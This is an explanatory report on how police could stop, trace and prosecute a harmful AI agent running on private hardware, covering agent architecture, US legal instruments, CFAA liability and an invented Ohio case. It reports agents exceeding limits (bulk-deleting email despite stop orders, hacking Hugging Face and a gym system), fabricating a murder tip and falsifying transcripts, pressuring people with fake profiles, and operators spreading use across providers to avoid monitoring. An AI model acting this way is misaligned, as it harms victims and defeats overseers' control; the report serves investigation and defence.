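# How police respond to a harmful AI agent running on private hardware

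## What a privately run agent consists of and who can stop each part

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks through tools such as a command line, a web browser or online accounts, with little human supervision. AI companies run agents on their own servers, but a private person can also run one on a home computer, a small office server or a rented machine. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is a popular open-source program for doing so. Krebs on Security (2026) described it as most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life, including the inbox, calendar, files and chat apps. It also acts without waiting for a prompt.

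An agent with enough access can break into systems, defraud people or harass them without anyone having told it to. Police know how to seize a computer and have taken down networks of hacked machines. An agent is harder to stop than a single computer because its parts may be in different places and controlled by different people, some of whom may not know they are involved.

### The parts

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, the forensic researchers Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw to see what an investigator would find. They installed it on a test machine, performed one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk made before and after each one. They studied one version on one operating system, and other agent programs arrange their files differently, but most agents have the same main components.

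The model is the trained network that produces the agent's text and decisions. It can run on the servers of a model provider, a company that sells access to it over the internet. It can also be an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so no company can withdraw it. The agent program is ordinary software that feeds text to the model, carries out the model's requests, and holds the agent's memory and credentials. In OpenClaw, the program's central process runs around the clock, receives messages from services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and runs the tools. The host machine is the computer that runs the program. It can be in someone's home, but Gruber and Hilgert note that people commonly run OpenClaw on rented cloud machines.

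Most of the agent's other parts are files. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent use an account or service, including the key through which a provider bills for use of its model. The agent's memory is stored in plain text files, including a daily log and a longer-term file that the program adds to the model's instructions. Other text files set the agent's name, personality and limits. Another file lists scheduled jobs, which the program starts at set times even if nobody has sent it a message. The program can also start subagents, which are temporary helpers that work on part of a task under the main agent's authority.

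OpenClaw keeps nearly all of these files in one hidden folder. Someone who copies that folder to a second computer, installs OpenClaw there and gives it access to a model has most of what they need to run a second copy of the agent.

An agent may use outside accounts, such as an email address, a payment account or a rented server. Like a provider's model, these are on other companies' systems, not the host machine. Police who seize the computer also take the passwords stored on it, but the accounts stay open until someone closes them.

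### How text becomes an action

A model on its own only produces text. Suppose an agent is looking for flaws in a website. The program sends the model a long document with the standing instructions, some of the memory, the task and a list of available tools. The model returns text that may include a request to use a tool, with the tool's name and details such as a command to run. The program runs that command on the host machine and sends the result back to the model, which produces the next request. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no request.

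The program is the natural place for safeguards because nothing reaches a victim unless the program executes it. OpenClaw can hold a risky request until a person approves it, and it can run commands in a sealed-off environment with no network access. But these protections depend on how the program was configured by the operator, the person who set up the agent and can change or stop it. James Wilson, a technology editor interviewed by Krebs on Security, thought that a lot of people simply start OpenClaw on a laptop without isolating it.

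Stopping the program therefore stops the agent's actions on that machine, even if the model is still available. Separate software that the agent has already installed or started may keep running. Removing the model is less certain to work. Without a model, the program has no new requests to carry out, but OpenClaw allows a change of model during a session, so a program with a second model available can continue.

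Telling an agent to stop may not stop it, because the order is only more text for the model. An operator who truthfully tells police that they ordered the agent to stop may therefore still have it running. In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting email in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, even though she had instructed it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security reports that Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but this did not work and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

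### Four arrangements

Who can intervene depends mainly on where the program runs and where the model runs. The table below covers four common arrangements. In the table, "police" means police acting with whatever warrant or court order the step requires.

| Arrangement | Operator | Police | Model provider | Cloud host | Internet provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program on a local machine, provider's model | Can end the program, switch off the machine or cancel the model key | Can seize the machine and contact the provider | Can close the account, which halts the agent unless it has another model | Has no role | Can cut the line, which separates the agent from its model and its victims |
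| Program on a local machine, open-weight model | Can end the program or switch off the machine | Can seize the machine | Can do nothing | Has no role | Can cut the line, but the agent keeps running on the machine |
| Program on a rented cloud server | Can end the program remotely or delete the server | Must go through the host; seizing the operator's own computer leaves the agent running | Can close the account, if the agent uses a provider's model | Can suspend the server and preserve its disk | Can cut the operator's home line, which leaves the agent running |
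| Several copies in different places | Must stop every copy, and so must know where each one is | Need a separate seizure or request for each machine, perhaps in another country | Can close the accounts it can link to the copies | Can suspend only the servers it rents out | Can cut only the lines it supplies |

Cutting the wrong connection can make things worse. If the agent runs on a rented server, disconnecting the operator's house leaves the agent running and may lock out the one person who could have logged in and shut it down. If the agent runs in the house, a second connection, such as a mobile phone's, can replace the line the internet provider cut.

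Model providers have more power than the table may suggest, because they can see how customers use their models. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alerted police to a conversation in which a user had allegedly threatened a shooting at a sheriff's office in Florida. Officers went to the woman's home and arrested her. The case shows that a provider's report can lead police to a customer, although it concerned a person's own words, and an agent's traffic may be harder to interpret.

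Besides closing one customer's account, a provider can take the far larger step of withdrawing a model altogether. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). If an agent uses an open-weight model run at home, the provider can take neither step, and nobody outside the house sees what the model produces.

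Perez, a law professor, argues that control over agents is so divided that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. He tested his wider theory on 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly eighty percent of them. When agentic systems could have been stopped but weren't, people mostly lacked the technical means and less often the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, which cover AI harms of every kind, so the eighty percent figure is weak evidence about agents in private homes. The finding about technical means does fit the table, though, because a warrant for a house in one city gives police no way to switch off a server in another.

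The table also assumes that the operator is easy to identify, but sometimes the machine belongs to somebody else. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw on thousands of systems without their owners' consent. Outsiders can also take over an agent that its owner installed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, through which a stranger could read every credential the agent used and insert messages into its conversations. So an owner who tells police "I never asked for this" may be lying, but it may also be that the agent went beyond its instructions, a stranger gave it new ones, or the owner didn't know it was there.

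### How an agent run by a company differs

When an AI company's own agent causes harm, police can call the company, which has engineers who can shut the system down, logs of what it did, and lawyers who will answer a court order. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own systems four days later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November over that intrusion and other alleged failures.

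Identifying the company involved does not settle whether anyone committed a crime. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported in late September that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation into the intrusions that several AI companies had disclosed. Those companies had at least come forward, whereas a private operator may be asleep, away, afraid of prosecution or unaware that anything has happened. The only full record of the agent's actions may also be on the machine causing the harm.

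### Whether police have seized such a machine

News searches in early December 2026 found no report of a police force seizing a private machine because of an agent's own conduct. The searches would have missed any unannounced seizure.

In the closest well-documented case, a small one, an Australian man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, running on a Claude model, to book a gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person in first place. When Andrew told it to undo the change, it could not.

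Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) presents this as Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber security agency, responded by warning the public about agents that reach a goal by unintended means. It advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review what they do (ASD, 2026). Neither Sharma nor ASD describes any police involvement, which is unsurprising given that the damage was a lost place on a waiting list.

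Two other cases from 2026 come close. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*, reported that an autonomous agent scanned a Spanish company's systems for weaknesses and then gained access to files and data, and that the incident was under investigation. In Japan, a 15-year-old faces charges of business obstruction over an attack that deleted more than 46,000 accounts at an anime company, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). The teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to develop the attack software, which makes this a familiar kind of case in which a person chose the target and used AI as a tool.

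### An invented case

With no real seizure to follow, an invented case has to show the decisions that police would face. Nothing in it happened.

An agent runs on a desktop computer in a rented house in Ohio. Its operator told it to earn money by finding software flaws, which can be lawful because many companies pay people who report flaws to them. The agent has instead broken into the booking systems of three dental clinics in two states and is demanding payment from the clinics. It runs an open-weight model on the desktop and switches to a provider's model when the local one is unavailable. A second copy runs on a rented server in Germany. The operator says they never asked for any of this.

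This case combines all four arrangements. The model provider can close the account that the agent falls back on, but the desktop will keep running on its local model. The internet provider in Ohio can cut off the house, but the German copy will still be able to reach the clinics. The German hosting company can suspend that copy's server if someone with the authority asks, but the desktop will keep running. The clinics can repair the flaws and change their passwords, but this protects only those three clinics. The operator could perhaps stop both copies within minutes, if they know about the second one and are willing to help.

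Police would work through the case in roughly this order:

1. Recognise that an agent is behind the three break-ins, and trace it to the house in Ohio.
2. Find a legal basis for acting, although the only person in view denies having intended the harm.
3. Enter the house and seize the desktop.
4. Decide, on reaching the desktop, whether to cut its network connection, cut its power or leave it on.
5. Preserve the evidence on it and read what the agent did and what the operator had told it to do.
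6. Check whether the break-ins and payment demands have stopped.
7. Act against the copy in Germany and any others that come to light.

The order can vary. If investigators learn of the German server before they enter the house, they may want the hosting company to suspend it at the moment they reach the desktop.

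## Recognising an agent's work and tracing it to a machine

In the invented case, police start with complaints from three dental clinics. Each clinic reports a break-in and a demand for payment, and none has a reason to mention an agent. The clinics are in two states, so different forces may hold the complaints, and somebody has to notice that they match.

Investigators then want to know whether an agent did this and which machine it ran on. They can start tracing the machine before they know whether an agent was involved, because an agent leaves behind network addresses, account records and bills just as a person does. Suspecting an agent mostly changes what officers prepare for, such as a second copy elsewhere, jobs scheduled to start later, or an operator who doesn't know what happened.

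### Signs that an agent did it

Scott Shambaugh, the target of a hostile post by an AI agent, made one of the most careful public attempts to tell an agent from a person. He helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to the library. Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking his character. He examined the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

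Shambaugh first checked when the agent was active. It worked through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub's public records showed MJ Rathbun active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into that period. One person couldn't have kept that up, but an ordinary script or a few people working in shifts could have. The records also don't show whether someone was giving the agent orders during that time. Shambaugh then sorted the activity by time of day, which can sometimes place a suspect in a time zone, but the agent was often replying to other people, so the pattern mostly reflected when US users were awake.

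Pace is a similar clue. Shambaugh thought the agent had researched him and written successive posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could by hand. But criminals used automated tools long before agents existed, and an operator can slow an agent down.

He could also compare the writing. The agent's posts had the usual marks of AI text, including dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions and an unvarying tone. The statement the operator later published was rambling and had spelling mistakes. It also had curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggested that someone had written it in a word processor and pasted it in. Such a comparison is more useful than a general impression that a text "sounds like AI", because many people paste AI text into their own messages and an operator can tell an agent to make mistakes.

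Known software can leave traces too. MJ Rathbun's account carried a label identifying it as an OpenClaw agent, and everything it did was possible through GitHub's command-line tool. But anyone can add or remove such a label. An early Tsinghua University study, cited by The Shamblog, estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

The agent's own account is no more reliable. In one comment, MJ Rathbun wrote both that its operator had given it guidance after the incident and that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh advised against relying much on the comment.

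The operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said the agent ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer kept separate from the operator's own files) and had its own accounts. They said their messages to it were typically five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

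Shambaugh then gave odds on who was behind the post:

- **75% that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's instruction or approval.** The 59 hours, the speed and the style all fit this. So does the agent's apology, after which the original post stayed up, as if nobody was supervising.
- **20% that the operator ordered it or saw it and let it happen.** The operator was anonymous, could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours, and may have made up the statement and the personality file published with it.
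- **5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent.** No agent was known to have made this kind of attack before.

These estimates come from one man, who was the target. But a detective would have much the same list and get stuck at the same point, because the only activity logs available to outsiders were GitHub's. The provider's records and the logs on the machine could narrow the possibilities much further, which is another reason to start tracing early.

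An agent can also pass for a person. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on an Anthropic model had targeted real people during a cybersecurity test. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the person overseeing a software project. An account holder may therefore not be a real person, even if the account has a history and seems to have friends.

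### From the victim's logs to a street address

The clinics can give police their own logs without a court order. Investigators need the network address that each intrusion came from and the exact time, including the time zone, because internet providers often reassign addresses. They also need the port number, because some providers put many customers behind one address at once and, without the port, may only be able to supply a list of households.

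From there on, companies hold most of the records. In the United States, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets a stricter legal standard for obtaining more revealing information. The table also includes one order from a separate statute, for monitoring connections as they happen.

| Instrument | What it takes | What it yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preservation request, 18 U.S.C. 2703(f) | A letter from police | No records yet, but the company must keep what it already has for 90 days, and for 90 more if police renew the request |
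| Subpoena, 2703(c)(2) | A grand jury, trial or authorised administrative subpoena, usually with no judge's approval beforehand | Name, address, session times, assigned network addresses, length of service and means of payment |
| Court order, 2703(d) | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Further account records, such as detailed connection logs, but no contents when used without notice to the customer |
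| Warrant, 2703 | Probable cause, shown to a judge | Contents, such as emails, stored files, and text sent to and from a model |
| Emergency disclosure, 2702(b)(8) for contents and 2702(c)(4) for records | The company's good-faith belief that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | Whatever relevant material the company chooses to hand over |
| Pen register or trap-and-trace order, 18 U.S.C. 3123 | A certification that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation | The addresses a line connects to, live, for up to 60 days, without contents |

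Police would send preservation requests first. No general US law requires internet providers to keep records of which customer had which IP address, so a provider can delete the record linking an IP address to a house while a prosecutor is still drafting a subpoena.

Suppose the payment demands came from a webmail account. A subpoena to the email company yields the name given at sign-up, which may be false, and the IP addresses used to log in, which are often more useful. Public registries show which company holds each IP address. If that company is a home internet provider, a second subpoena yields the subscriber's name and the street address where the service is installed. In the invented case, this leads to the house in Ohio. Some of the logins may lead instead to the German hosting company, whose records are abroad and have to be sought through other legal routes.

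Police need a warrant to get the contents of the webmail account. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government cannot compel a provider to hand over a customer's emails without one.

Subscriber details have much less protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's past location records. Several federal appeals courts have since declined to extend that ruling to the name behind an internet address. Canada is stricter, because its Supreme Court held in *R. v. Bykovets* (2024) that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses. Canadian police therefore generally need a judge's authorisation even to obtain the address from a company.

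In 2026 the US Supreme Court took up *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about geofence warrants, which police use to get a company's records of which phones were near a place at a given time. These warrants help police identify people who were at a known crime scene. An investigator tracing an agent usually has an account or online address and needs to find the machine's location, so they are unlikely to need a geofence warrant to find a desktop computer that stays in someone's home.

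### The model account and the money

At the same time, police can seek the records that the Ohio agent creates at a provider each time it falls back on that company's model. A subpoena can yield the customer's name, payment card and login addresses. The exchanges between the agent and the model are much more revealing, because they may include the agent's instructions and the commands it requested. Police should get a warrant for those exchanges, which is the safest choice because the 1986 statute doesn't mention AI models. A model provider probably fits the statute's category of "remote computing service", which covers processing sold to the public, but a court could later disagree.

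The right provider can be hard to find because the clinics' logs may not show which model the agent used. A provider can search its own records for a clinic's web address, and some already look for abuse on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) gives internal labels to groups it sees misusing its models, so a provider may already have linked several accounts together.

Such searches can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs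 of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further incidents of similar severity. The first search missed an incident even though the company was examining transcripts of its own tests and training and had every reason to be thorough. Police asking about a customer would do better to supply exact times and addresses than to ask for anything suspicious.

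Payments may connect the two lines. The operator pays for the German server and perhaps the model account, and a subpoena to the card company can identify the cardholder. The demands to the clinics must also include payment instructions. If the same person's card paid for the model account and the internet service at the house, police have a much stronger case than with the network address alone. If the agent uses only an open-weight model on a machine the operator already owned, there is no model payment to trace.

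Police may also alert the agent when they send a company a legal demand. Many companies tell customers about these demands unless a court forbids it, and an agent with access to its operator's inbox may read the notice before the operator does. Under 18 U.S.C. 2705(b), a judge can order the company not to tell the customer if notice could lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise the investigation. That power covers subpoenas, court orders and warrants, but the text doesn't mention preservation requests, so police can only ask a company to keep those confidential.

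Emergency disclosure would be faster, but it probably isn't available here because demanding money from dental clinics does not by itself threaten anyone's life. It might be available if the agent had locked a hospital out of its patient records. Even then, police could not use this provision to compel the company to disclose.

### How investigators made the link in 2026

Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's August technical report explains how the two companies identified the source.

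The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged activity on its research systems that at first seemed unrelated to the incident. Investigators traced that activity to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files. The files included Hugging Face passwords and keys.

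OpenAI told Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, so both companies had evidence of the same theft. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation, but together they made the connection hard to doubt.

Police could also have reached the same storage account from Hugging Face's side, by asking the storage company who had logged in to it. That could have led them to the wrong person first, because the account belonged to an ordinary user whose credentials had leaked onto the internet. The agents had been using those credentials since at least July 9.

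The two sides made the link quickly once they compared what they had, but OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On June 27 an alert led staff to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The same case shows that counting the names in a log can be misleading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents chose their own names and gave one another assignments, so an outsider might have mistaken one company's tests for the work of a large criminal group. METR's investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very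 long transcripts. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so police should check even an agent's own log against other records.

Philadelphia police had an AI agent's message on their system for almost three months without knowing that an agent had sent it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the message was submitted through the department's website for unsolved murders at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. It began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing a person who matched the description near the street named on the page. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had made it up while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting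 forms.

The department's system marked the tip as spam, and homicide detectives never received it. Officials did not explain why the filter caught it, so it is unclear whether it would catch a similar tip. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told police on October 7, 81 days after the agent sent it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Nothing in the tip's wording showed that an agent had written it, and a vague late-night tip from a stranger is the kind of message such a website is set up to receive. Anthropic found the tip by looking at its own records. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company briefed the White House and notified each government agency whose website was involved in this and similar cases. One of them, the State Department, received 20 incomplete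 visa applications from an Anthropic agent and processed none of them, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure of such incidents. If an open-weight model on somebody's desktop had sent the same tip, no AI company would have had a transcript to disclose. Police would have had only whatever address and time the website recorded.

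Nine investigators at the security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours studying reported OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They used only public data (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). Web archives and public scanning services had kept copies of some of the agents' requests. From these, the team inferred that the agents had probably started with an ordinary research task, such as collecting prescription statistics, and had used other websites to get around limits on their internet access.

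The mismatch between effort and reward is a useful sign of an agent's work. The agents went to great lengths to get data that, as far as the investigators knew, was already public, which a human thief would have little reason to do. This sign wouldn't help with the dental clinics, because human criminals also demand money.

The public trail was also incomplete. Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. According to the bdnews24 article on the Philadelphia tip, an OpenAI agent did access private data from Australia's Medicare system. Police with legal powers could ask the intermediary services for non-public records, though the services may no longer have them.

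### When the trace leads to the wrong person

Police can subpoena an internet provider to learn who pays for the connection. The house in Ohio is rented, so the subscriber may be a landlord who lives elsewhere or one of several housemates. A neighbour who knows the wireless password could also have used the connection. Police may still be able to get a search warrant. In a 2007 case, a federal appeals court upheld a warrant for a house based on its network address because the judges thought the source was likely inside, although somebody outside could have used the connection. But probable cause to search a house requires much less evidence than showing which resident ran the agent.

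Proxies cause a different kind of mistake. A proxy forwards traffic, so the victim sees the proxy's address instead of the sender's. It may be a commercial service with a subscription record, or a device in the home of someone who doesn't know that strangers are using it. An agent can also turn an ordinary web service into a proxy. OpenAI's agents sent some of their traffic to Hugging Face through another organisation's application, hosted by the cloud company Modal. Investigators who traced the traffic only as far as that application would have questioned another victim.

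The owner of the machine may be a victim even when the agent is on it. Police cannot tell from a network address whether the owner is a willing operator or someone whose computer received OpenClaw in the Cline attack.

Before going to the house, police should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the network address, such as a card payment for the model account or a login to the webmail account from the suspect's phone. A pen register order on the house's line could show whether traffic is still going from the house to the clinics. It might also show regular connections to a server in Germany, which would be a first hint of the second copy. If the connections suggest that someone outside the house is controlling the machine, officers should be ready to treat the resident as a witness.

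Claims of responsibility need checking too. When Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward, he told them to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person controlled the account, which would be hard to fake, but not who they were or whether they had controlled it when the agent published the attack.

### Identifiers for agents

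Much of this work would be unnecessary if agents carried something like a number plate. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes one version, in which each running instance of an AI system would have its own identifier. The identifier would be linked to information that others could look up, so an investigator could learn whom to contact after an incident. Under Web Bot Auth, a more technical scheme, automated software signs its web requests with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a published key, which makes it hard for one agent to impersonate another.

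An operator who wants to hide can leave the identifier out. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can remove the code that attaches it, and with an open-weight model there is no provider to require it. A missing identifier would be informative only if most legitimate agents carried one and websites restricted automated visitors that did not. The operator would then have to make the agent pass as a person or steal somebody else's identifier. If the identifier were stolen, police would trace the agent to the theft victim instead of the operator, much as the storage account in the Hugging Face case belonged to a user whose credentials had leaked.

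Identifiers would work best for tracing people who aren't hiding. If Andrew's agent had carried one, the Australian gym could have contacted him as soon as the agent removed another customer from the waiting list. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted to stay anonymous and would probably have ignored a voluntary scheme. A platform that had to verify and record who ran each agent account could have given police a name in response to a subpoena. But it would also hold the names of many people who had done nothing wrong and may have had good reasons to stay anonymous.

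Companies that pay for reports of software flaws could require agents to carry identifiers. An operator who wanted to be paid, like the one in Ohio, would have a strong reason to comply. If the agent program attached the identifier to every request and the agent couldn't turn it off, the clinics' logs would have contained it from the first intrusion.

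## Finding an offence when no person intended the harm

Police who have traced the break-ins to the house in Ohio still have to identify a crime before they can search it. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a judge can issue a search warrant only on probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described this as a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. Harm alone doesn't meet that test, because most computer crimes require a person to have acted with intent or knowledge, and an agent isn't a person. If nobody had the required state of mind, there may be no offence, even though the break-ins had three victims.

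The problem comes up again at trial, where the standard of proof is much higher. Even if police have enough for a warrant on the first day, prosecutors may find months later that they can't charge anyone.

### What the federal hacking law requires

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Four of its offences could cover a break-in by an AI agent.

| Offence | What the person must do | State of mind | Maximum prison term, first offence |
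| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a)(2)(C) | Access a computer without authorisation, or go beyond authorised access, and obtain information | Must intend the access | 1 year, or 5 if the motive was financial gain, the aim was another crime or civil wrong, or the information was worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A) | Send a program, code or command that damages a computer without authorisation | Must know of the sending and intend the damage | 1 year, or 10 if a listed serious harm results |
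| (a)(5)(B) | Access a computer without authorisation and damage it | Must intend the access and be reckless about the damage | 1 year, or 5 if a listed serious harm results |
| (a)(5)(C) | Access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss | Must intend the access; no state of mind needed for the damage | 1 year |

All four apply to "protected" computers, which include any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce. In practice that covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including the clinics' booking systems.

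"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Copying an appointment list probably isn't damage, but deleting appointments is. The Australian gym agent caused damage in this sense when it removed another customer from the waiting list. "Loss" means the victim's reasonable costs, such as those of investigating the break-in and restoring data. One of the listed serious harms is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and federal prosecutors can add the three clinics' costs together to reach that amount. Another is a potential impairment of someone's medical treatment, which could matter if the agent moved dental appointments.

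The recklessness in (a)(5)(B) concerns the damage. The person must still have intended the unauthorised access, so an operator who was merely reckless about whether the agent would break into anything doesn't meet that requirement.

### Four kinds of operator

The next table applies the offences to four people who might own the desktop in Ohio.

| Operator | (a)(2)(C) | (a)(5)(A) | (a)(5)(B) | (a)(5)(C) |
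| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered the intrusion | Yes, if the agent obtained information | Only if they also intended damage | Yes, if they were reckless about damage that followed | Yes, if damage and loss followed |
| Was reckless about what the agent might do | Probably not | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Knew nothing | No | No | No | No |
| Learned of it and left the agent running | Arguably, for later intrusions | Only if they intended later damage | Arguably, for later intrusions that cause damage | Arguably, for later intrusions that cause damage and loss |

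An offence is easy to find when an operator ordered the break-ins. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, predicts that courts will treat the agent as a tool and attribute the intent to the person who gave the order. Another federal provision, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so the operator can't escape liability by pointing out that the agent ran the commands.

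It is harder to find an offence when the operator was reckless, for example by giving the agent full internet access, turning off the step where a person approves risky requests, and telling it to make money. Alston & Bird suggests that a court might ask whether a break-in was so foreseeable that running the agent amounted to knowing participation. But foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and a person can foresee something without intending it.

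Prosecutors could try wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats someone as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the person believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, which is a stricter test than recklessness. An operator who saw a log entry about a clinic's patient database and then switched off the log might qualify. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who told the agent "you respond, dont ask me", probably wouldn't on that evidence alone, because a person can want not to be bothered without suspecting a crime. Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, and three of the four offences require the person to intend the access. A prosecutor would have to argue that someone who knows an agent will break in, and lets it, intends the break-in.

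An operator who knew nothing has committed none of these offences, but someone else may have, such as a stranger who took over the agent and gave it new instructions.

If the operator found out what the agent was doing, their liability depends partly on when. If they learned on Tuesday that it had entered one clinic's system, that knowledge can't make Monday's intrusion their crime. If there was another intrusion on Wednesday, a prosecutor could argue that they chose to keep supplying the machine, the electricity and the credentials. The defence would reply that doing nothing is usually a crime only when the law imposes a duty to act, although courts sometimes find that a person who created the danger has such a duty. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if the operator did something after finding out, such as renewing the German server or spending a clinic's payment. The agent's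 files may show what the operator had read by then.

### A worm and a car update

Lawyers who think the CFAA can apply to an operator who didn't plan the harm often cite the case of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who released a worm, a program that copies itself, in November 1988. Morris wanted to expose weak security and tried to keep the worm unobtrusive. Before copying itself to a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. Programmers could block the worm by faking a "yes", so Morris made it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". That was far too often. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed, and dealing with the worm cost each site an estimated $200 to more than $53,000.

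In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction and held that the government did not have to prove he intended the harm. It read "intentionally" as applying to the access and not to the damage that followed. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but (a)(5)(C) follows the same pattern. An operator who intended one break-in therefore can't escape liability for the damage by saying that the agent went further than expected.

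But Morris had built the worm to enter computers on which he had no account, by exploiting bugs and guessing passwords. He intended the break-ins and misjudged how often the worm would copy itself. The Ohio operator denies intending any break-in, and part of the Second Circuit's opinion helps them. The court relied on a Senate report, according to which Congress meant to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

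A car owner in Georgia later persuaded a judge to accept a low standard of intent. Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021) describes *Bowen v. Porsche*, in which the owner of a 2011 Porsche said that a software update had made the car's communications unit restart almost continuously. Porsche asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the owner had not shown that Porsche intended to access the unit. The judge let the CFAA claim continue and held that the access only had to be more than "a careless or inadvertent mistake".

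Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, cite both cases to argue that a company could be liable for a break-in by its AI. *Bowen* is weak support because it was a civil case at a stage where the judge had to assume the owner's claims were true, and Porsche denied that it could update the units remotely. Seyfarth later reported a proposed settlement, so nobody had to prove what Porsche intended.

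The alleged conduct was also quite different from running an agent. A carmaker chooses what an update contains and which cars receive it, whereas the Ohio operator may have chosen neither the commands nor the clinics. In a similar dispute, *Bui-Ford v. Tesla, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Tesla did not appear to contest that it had knowingly sent the updates, and the parties argued over whether it had intended to damage the batteries.

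### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work

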